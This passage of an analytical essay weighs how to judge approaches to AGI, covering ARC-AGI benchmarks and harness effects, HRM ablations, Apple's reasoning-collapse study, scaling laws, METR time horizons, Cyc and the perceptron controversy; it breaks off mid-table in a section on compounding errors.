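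Both sides could claim o3 as support. Chollet had said that making LLMs bigger would not be enough, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models without the extra reasoning that o3 does still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. But o3 is an LLM. If training a model to reason was a new discovery, the result counts against the claim that LLMs could reach AGI as they stood in 2019, but it doesn't show that LLMs were the wrong foundation.

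Chollet's team thought the 2024 contest had shown the need for a harder version. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. Commercial models did better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq scored 54%, at $30 a puzzle, with software that made Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly.

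By then, the ARC Prize Foundation suspected that developers' training data had weakened both versions of the benchmark. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. In a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor this code. The model still used the code correctly in its written reasoning, evidently because its training data included plenty of ARC material.

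The foundation is more worried that a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles would then be new but very similar to ones in the training data. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. The model's knowledge of the colour code is good evidence that it was familiar with the format, but weak evidence of training on that scale.

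ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the purpose of the controls or how to win. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player took compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system scores 25% on a level if it takes twice as many actions as a person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A low total can therefore come from finishing levels inefficiently or from not finishing them. The best score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

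### How much of the work the harness does

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. During early trials of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a harness designed for particular games mostly measures its designers' ingenuity, and decided to keep such results off its official leaderboard.

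The official set-up had its own weakness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once the record became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its recent moves and some brief notes, but not to the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but the company's criticism still seems fair because these settings contain no hints about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

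In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on hidden games with two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the day the model launched. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before acting:

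| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting. Without that, its best score was 62.7%.

Supporters of the higher figure can point out that Astra, at its maximum setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The human players could also remember what they had just been thinking, so a harness that takes this ability away from a model makes the comparison less fair.

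TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the sceptical case that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which TNW still considers an enormous jump. TNW also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that gain a lot from better software.

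The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the 99.9% score is more informative about what an LLM-based system can learn to do, because nobody building a useful system would throw away its reasoning after each step. The higher score does not show that the system is cheap. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

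The result is also evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next, and ARC Prize described them as "compact symbolic world models". But a game with a few fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen or a business. Keeping the games hidden also doesn't rule out that a developer trained its model on thousands of imitations.

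ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. But it also describes the ARC-AGI series as a measure of the gap between current AI and AGI. If a system can get a near-perfect score on the test and still fall short of AGI, the test measures only part of that gap.

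Changes to a harness can also distort comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so any improvement in scores between January and March of that year could be partly due to the upgrade.

### A brain-inspired design that got too much credit

Even when a score is genuine, people can draw the wrong conclusion about why a system did well. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. Its design was inspired by the way the brain processes information at different speeds, with one module that plans slowly and another that works out the details quickly. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training the model on about 1,000 puzzles. Posts about HRM attracted more than four million views, and its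 success looked like evidence that copying the brain could beat scaling.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize first checked HRM's score. HRM got 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it.

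- The two-speed design made little difference. When the team swapped it for an ordinary transformer (the standard LLM design) with the same number of parameters, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, even though nobody had tuned the replacement.
- Repeated refinement mattered a lot. HRM feeds its draft answer back into itself and tries to improve it. Allowing one round of this added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using refinement during training.
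- Most of the score came from training on the puzzles in the test. HRM trained on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, though never on their answers. When the team removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.
- Altered copies of the puzzles, such as rotated or recoloured ones, were essential in training, but 300 copies of each worked almost as well as the 1,000 that the developers had used.

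Training on the worked examples was legitimate, since they are there to teach the rule. But HRM had learned to associate each puzzle's identification code with a rule, and it could not attempt a puzzle whose code it had not seen in training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found the same dependence in HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model. When the researchers replaced the correct code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. They also found that a majority vote over 1,000 attempts scored 10.75 points higher than a single attempt. HRM was much less flexible than people had assumed when they read its score as a sign of general reasoning.

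HRM still had some good ideas. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) agrees that the separate modules were not the main reason for HRM's performance, but its improved version of the model raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. Refinement may well be useful in other systems too. The ablations mainly undermined the claim that the brain-inspired structure was responsible for HRM's performance, and that claim was why many people had found the result exciting.

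### A failure that seemed to prove too much

The opposite mistake is to treat a bad score as proof that an approach cannot work. Many readers took *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., Apple, June 2025) as proof that LLMs cannot really reason. The paper compared models that write out long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3. It tested them on puzzles that researchers can make harder one step at a time, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

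On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning raised the difficulty at which models failed, but that both kinds had the same fundamental limitations.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a very long answer. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15, and a model that has to list every move may run out of permitted output. The *Comment* also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In river-crossing puzzles of the kind Apple used, six or more pairs can never get across with a boat that holds three people,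 but the scoring program marked the models wrong for failing to do it. Its human author thanked Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", which is a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, although anyone can verify that these puzzles are impossible.

We would also expect a collapse to zero from a system that uses the right method but occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects its mistakes. It would complete seven disks on 88% of attempts, ten disks on 36%, and 13 disks on about 0.03%, even though it was equally accurate at every move.

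Several of Apple's findings still hold. Output limits cannot explain why reasoning brought no benefit on small puzzles, or why reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. The *Comment* also does not show that every failure on large puzzles came from an output limit or an impossible task. Models that lose track of a long procedure have a real weakness, which matters to anyone who wants to use them unaided for long jobs.

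The *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a short program that generates the moves. That would show whether a model knows the method, but a sceptic could reply that carrying it out is a separate skill. An LLM that can run its own programs might be able to do both. So the study is reasonable evidence about particular models in 2025, working without tools. It is very weak evidence that the approach can never produce AGI, because if reasoning can delay the collapse, better reasoning may delay it further.

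### What a good test can establish

A test of an approach should use questions that the developers have not seen and that differ from the published examples. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and its designers deliberately gave the private games different mechanics. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models through their developers' own servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. Someone independent also has to check the answer key, because FrontierMath had errors even though its questions were kept secret.

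To test whether a new design is better, researchers should compare it with a standard one that has the same data, harness and computing power. Matching the number of parameters is not enough. In ARC Prize's comparison, HRM used more computation than a transformer of the same size, which may explain part of its remaining five-point lead. Ablations can then show which components mattered. They would be particularly useful for determining which approach made a hybrid system succeed.

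Independent runs help to catch mistakes and flattering choices of settings. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The published rate at which Astra made up facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up. Outsiders can check such figures if they know the set-up. Before publishing its own comparisons, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the software and hardware it used.

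A success under these conditions can refute a claim that an approach cannot do something. For example, if an LLM-based system learns hidden games as efficiently as people do, that disproves the claim that such systems cannot learn any unfamiliar game. A failure is much weaker evidence against an approach, because a better harness or a corrected question might reverse it. Even the best-designed comparison covers only existing systems, so it cannot show whether a design that wins with 27 million parameters would still win with a trillion.

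## Extrapolating from partial results and from trends

Anyone who judges an approach to AGI has to guess how today's version would perform with more computing power, data or time. People often guess from a single early success or failure. A long run of results is a better basis, provided the causes of the trend continue and the results measure something AGI needs.

### The first-step fallacy and its opposite

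In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose programs could already prove theorems in elementary logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. That kind of search did not lead to general intelligence.

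The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such forecasts rested on a "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that limited early success does not justify predicting final success, because a serious obstacle may lie further on. Someone climbing a hill gets closer to the sky with every step but will never reach it that way. A forecast based on this fallacy may still be true, since an approach that does lead to AGI will also begin with small successes.

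The opposite error is to treat failure at a small scale as failure at any scale, and Dreyfus seems to have made it himself. Seymour Papert, a hostile reader, mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Russell Andersson built a ping-pong robot at Bell Labs in the 1980s. Neural networks are a more important example. They could read handwritten digits by the late 1980s, but most vision researchers preferred hand-designed methods until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large network on 1.2 million photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right label 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up in the same competition. The basic training method was decades old, and the biggest change was in the amount of data and computing power.

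Forecasters can't easily tell in advance which error they are making. Suppose one system's score doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, while a second system's score follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After three years the second system scores 7.94, and no realistic test could distinguish it from the first. After ten years the first scores 1,024 and the second 506, less than one doubling below its ceiling. Early failures are just as ambiguous, because a method that scores near zero may have a basic flaw or may be too small to work yet.

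### What scaling laws predict

Supporters of LLMs have something better than a few early successes, because the benefits of scaling follow a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment (token) that actually came next.
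- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

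L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes about 100 times as much computation, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 1.81

The sum of the two terms that scaling can reduce has fallen by half. The uncertainty about each token is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely options for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger one.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They then used their results to design a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, which beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model with about the same amount of training compute. This is better evidence for the formula than the fit, because the team chose the design before training the model.

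The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. They also calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the original team had probably run fewer than 500. Their own fit puts E at 1.82. If that is right, no model of this kind could reach the 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model. However, both versions have the same shape and predict a steady improvement that becomes more and more expensive.

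Neither version predicts which abilities a lower loss will bring. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a drop might come from better spelling, more facts or better reasoning. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss correctly and still be wrong about when, or whether, it leads to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by LLMs under human direction, counts scaling laws among the inputs to forecasts that carry real predictive signal. It also warns that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods.

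### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities do not improve as smoothly as the loss. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers cannot predict it, as they can the loss, by extrapolating from the small models' results. One of its examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

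Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring rules. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

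This explains many of the jumps, but it does not make abilities easy to forecast. A partly correct sum is no use to someone who needs the right answer, so the jump is real for that user. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. And forecasters cannot extrapolate an ability that nobody has measured.

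If abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, failure in small models is weak evidence about large ones. But someone who expects a missing ability to emerge later can say so after every failure, and no result will count against the claim unless they name a size at which the ability should appear.

### METR's time horizons

The most influential trend in what LLMs can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on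 the tasks they complete.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model several attempts at each task and fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should complete half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 72-minute tasks.

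The horizon was about an hour for the best models of early 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

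Estimates of the doubling time have varied a good deal. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours (about a working year) at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, for models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 40 months |
| METR, January 2026, for models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 17 months |
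| November 2026 update, as relayed by Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times | 20 months |

Extending the seven-month trend in early 2025 would have given a horizon of about seven hours by the autumn of 2026. The reported horizon is nearly six times as long.

METR had warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR's January revision (METR, 2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more only from 14 to 31, and a month later METR described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often left a recent model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

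The same analysis shows how much the number for a leading model can depend on details:

- METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.
- When the analyst left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Four machine-learning tasks caused most of the difference, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public ones.
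- When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A strictly better performance gave a worse result, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should help at the top of the range, though its full title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It is also harder to establish how long people take to complete long tasks, since few professionals will spend weeks on a test.

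Even with precise measurements, equal steps on a time-horizon chart may not represent equal increases in difficulty. On a chart that shows doublings as equal steps, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the first step is much easier. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can carry a model across that range. Some of the growth on METR's chart as models crossed that range was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This does little to discount the growth since then, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

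### What the trend supports and what it omits

The trend is strong evidence that developers can keep extending the length of well-defined software tasks that LLM-based systems complete. It also makes it hard to maintain that such systems will always lose track of a task after a few steps. It is weaker evidence that LLMs can reach AGI in their current form, because the latest models differ from the earliest in more than size. Developers also used reinforcement learning to teach LLMs to reason at length, and built better software around them. Extrapolating the trend assumes that such inventions will continue at the same rate.

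The tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. They come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and METR gives them to people who are new to the project. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics.

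Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

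In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam contrasts such figures with extrapolations of METR's chart. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations based on general capability scores give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the task length at OpenAI is growing far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

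OpenAI's figures support Naam at the 80% level but show much faster growth at 50%. If we apply METR's curve to the two published groups of tasks, treating them as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. The 50% horizon rises from 0.9 hours to 2.4, doubling about every five months. Two points are very weak evidence for a curve, especially at 80%, which lies well outside the published range. Still, they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. People who want an AI to take over a job need it to be dependable, but a 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can easily check the work and try again.

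The working week that METR reportedly found is still about 17 times as long as the 2.4 hours at OpenAI. Some of the difference comes from how the two organisations count human time. Naam notes that an expert who knows a field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's figures, which would account for most of the gap. The rest presumably reflects messier work.

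It is also unclear whether the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing spending. Developers could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but not indefinitely. The latest doubling time matches the tenfold annual growth the post described, so the slowdown had apparently not begun by November.

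AI could also speed up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure highly uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index behind the estimate also consists of easily checked tasks, so, like the time horizons, it may not reflect performance on tasks that are harder to check.

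### How money and hardware shape the evidence

LLMs have a long trend partly because companies kept paying for new models, which supplied the points on METR's chart. Supporters of scaling can answer that companies invested because the results were good. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes a version of this case. It draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision all began by encoding what experts knew. This helped at first, but search and learning overtook it as computers became cheaper. If Sutton is right, scaled systems have succeeded because their method is better, and most hand-designed alternatives will lose in the same way.

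Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains some of the same history differently. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and for decades there was no hardware well suited to this. The processors of the 1980s and 1990s did it slowly, but graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, turned out to do it very well. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another project did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

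Today's LLMs also benefit from fitting current chips well. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which keeps a chip's thousands of small processing units busy. Older language networks had to read one word at a time, which left most of those units idle. Hooker's example of a design that fits current chips badly is capsule networks, Hinton's idea for representing how parts make up an object. They need operations that existing chips and software handle inefficiently. Because such a design runs slowly, it produces weak results, which attract little money for a chip that would run it faster.

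Small trials do not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose one design has an error of 10/C^0.1 and another has an error of 20/C^0.2, where C is the amount of computation. At C = 1, the second design's error is twice as large. The two are equal at C = 1,024, and beyond that the second is better. A funder who compared them only at C = 100 would drop the second design, even though it does better with enough computation. Testing each design at several values of C would show that the second design's error falls faster, so a series of small experiments is more useful than a single one.

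Sarma and colleagues treat investment as evidence because investors make informed bets with their own money. Investment is a reasonable guide to what companies will build, but a poor guide to which approach is best, since investors also favour whatever works with the chips and staff they already have. A lack of results neither supports nor refutes an untested approach. However, the hardware lottery doesn't explain every disappointing idea, because most ideas that do badly on today's chips would do badly on any others.

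Sutton's lesson favours general methods that can use more computation. These may include reinforcement learning and world models, so the lesson doesn't settle the matter in favour of LLMs either. Sutton himself has questioned whether LLMs are a good example of it, because they depend so heavily on human-written text.

### Cyc and the promise of more knowledge

Companies and governments funded a rival approach for decades. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He believed that programs failed outside narrow tasks because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people stop buying things after they die. He planned for his team to write this knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic, until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

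In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected it to begin learning mainly from text in the mid-1990s. In a 1995 article he reported that Cyc had about a million statements, and the team was still writing them by hand. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, published in 2025, puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Even allowing for differences between a rule and a statement, Cyc received many times the knowledge Lenat first thought necessary.

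Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, found paying customers, and the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to answer researchers' questions about its patient records. But Cyc never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by reading, and when Lenat died in 2023 it was nowhere near general intelligence.

Lenat's supporters could always answer that Cyc needed more knowledge, just as supporters of LLMs can answer that a model needs more computation. Both replies can be reasonable, because a system may need more of something before it works. To tell a justified request from an excuse, one can check whether supporters predicted what the next increase would achieve, and whether they were right.

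By this standard, scaling has done much better than Cyc. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated to a model four times as large as any they had used for their formula, and it performed as they had hoped. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. These are OpenAI's own accounts of its successes, and the company mentions that some abilities remained hard to predict. The Cyc project's most important intermediate prediction, that Cyc would start learning by reading, failed. The project also didn't publish anything like a scaling law to predict how much Cyc would improve with each million statements.

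A defender of Cyc could object that $200 million over four decades was too little for a fair test, since Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. This is some reason to doubt the conclusion that logic-based systems can never work. But it doesn't excuse Lenat's missed predictions, because he chose the target and estimated what reaching it would take.

Successful predictions about scaling have concerned loss and tasks with checkable answers, so they justify confidence in further predictions of that kind. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it should reach a working month by about the summer of 2027, which anyone will be able to check. There is no comparable record of predictions about models' judgement. Someone who thinks more computation would enable models to design useful evaluations could make the claim testable by predicting how many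 evaluations from the next generation of models METR's staff will accept.

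## Arguments that an approach must work or cannot work

Trends can make a claim about an approach more or less likely but cannot settle it, and some researchers have tried to do so by proof. Their arguments usually combine mathematics, which is often sound, with a premise that connects it to real systems. A proof that networks of a certain kind cannot do a certain task is irrelevant to AGI unless the systems people build are of that kind and AGI requires that task. Novices cannot check the mathematics, and experts who check it often overlook the premise, which may be only a sentence or a choice of symbol.

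### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed the press the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. At the demonstration, an IBM computer simulated the machine and learned, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

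A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Whenever the output is wrong, a learning rule shifts the weights towards the right answer. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any set of weights gives the right answer on every training example, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The proof guarantees success only on tasks for which such weights exist, so it does not show that perceptrons must work in general.

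Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied those tasks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), in which there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give no, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give yes, so a is greater than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give yes, so b is greater than t.
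- Inputs 1 and 1 must give no, so a + b is at most t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t. This contradicts the last line, so no amount of training can help.

XOR is the smallest case of parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. The machines in the book were more powerful than the one above, because they had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the trained weights, and each detector could compute any function of the points connected to it. Minsky and Papert proved that even such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the image. Their theorems therefore covered machines with a single layer of trained weights and detectors that were each connected to only some of the points.

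A network with one more layer can compute XOR. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when only the first is active. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgement that still needed investigation. Many readers still took their book as a verdict on all neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Networks with a middle layer then learned XOR and parity, which did not contradict the theorems of 1969.

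*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes two claims that readers treated as one. Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, but nobody proved that networks with more layers could not handle complicated functions at any practical size.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined the usual story that the book *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks for more than a decade. He found that researchers at the time interpreted its proofs in different ways. In his account, the reading of the book as a decisive refutation owed a lot to the rise of symbolic AI, which was establishing itself as a discipline and competing for the same money and authority. People rewrote the history again after neural networks revived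 in the 1980s. The proofs did have an influence, but mostly because they suited a field that was already turning to symbolic methods.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun has used a much shorter piece of mathematics against LLMs since about 2023. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every step has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it cannot recover. The chance that an answer of n steps is correct is then

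P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has probability e of making a language model's answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls exponentially as n grows, and LeCun concluded that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. For small e, the model succeeds half the time when n ≈ 0.69/e.

| Error per step | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
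|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
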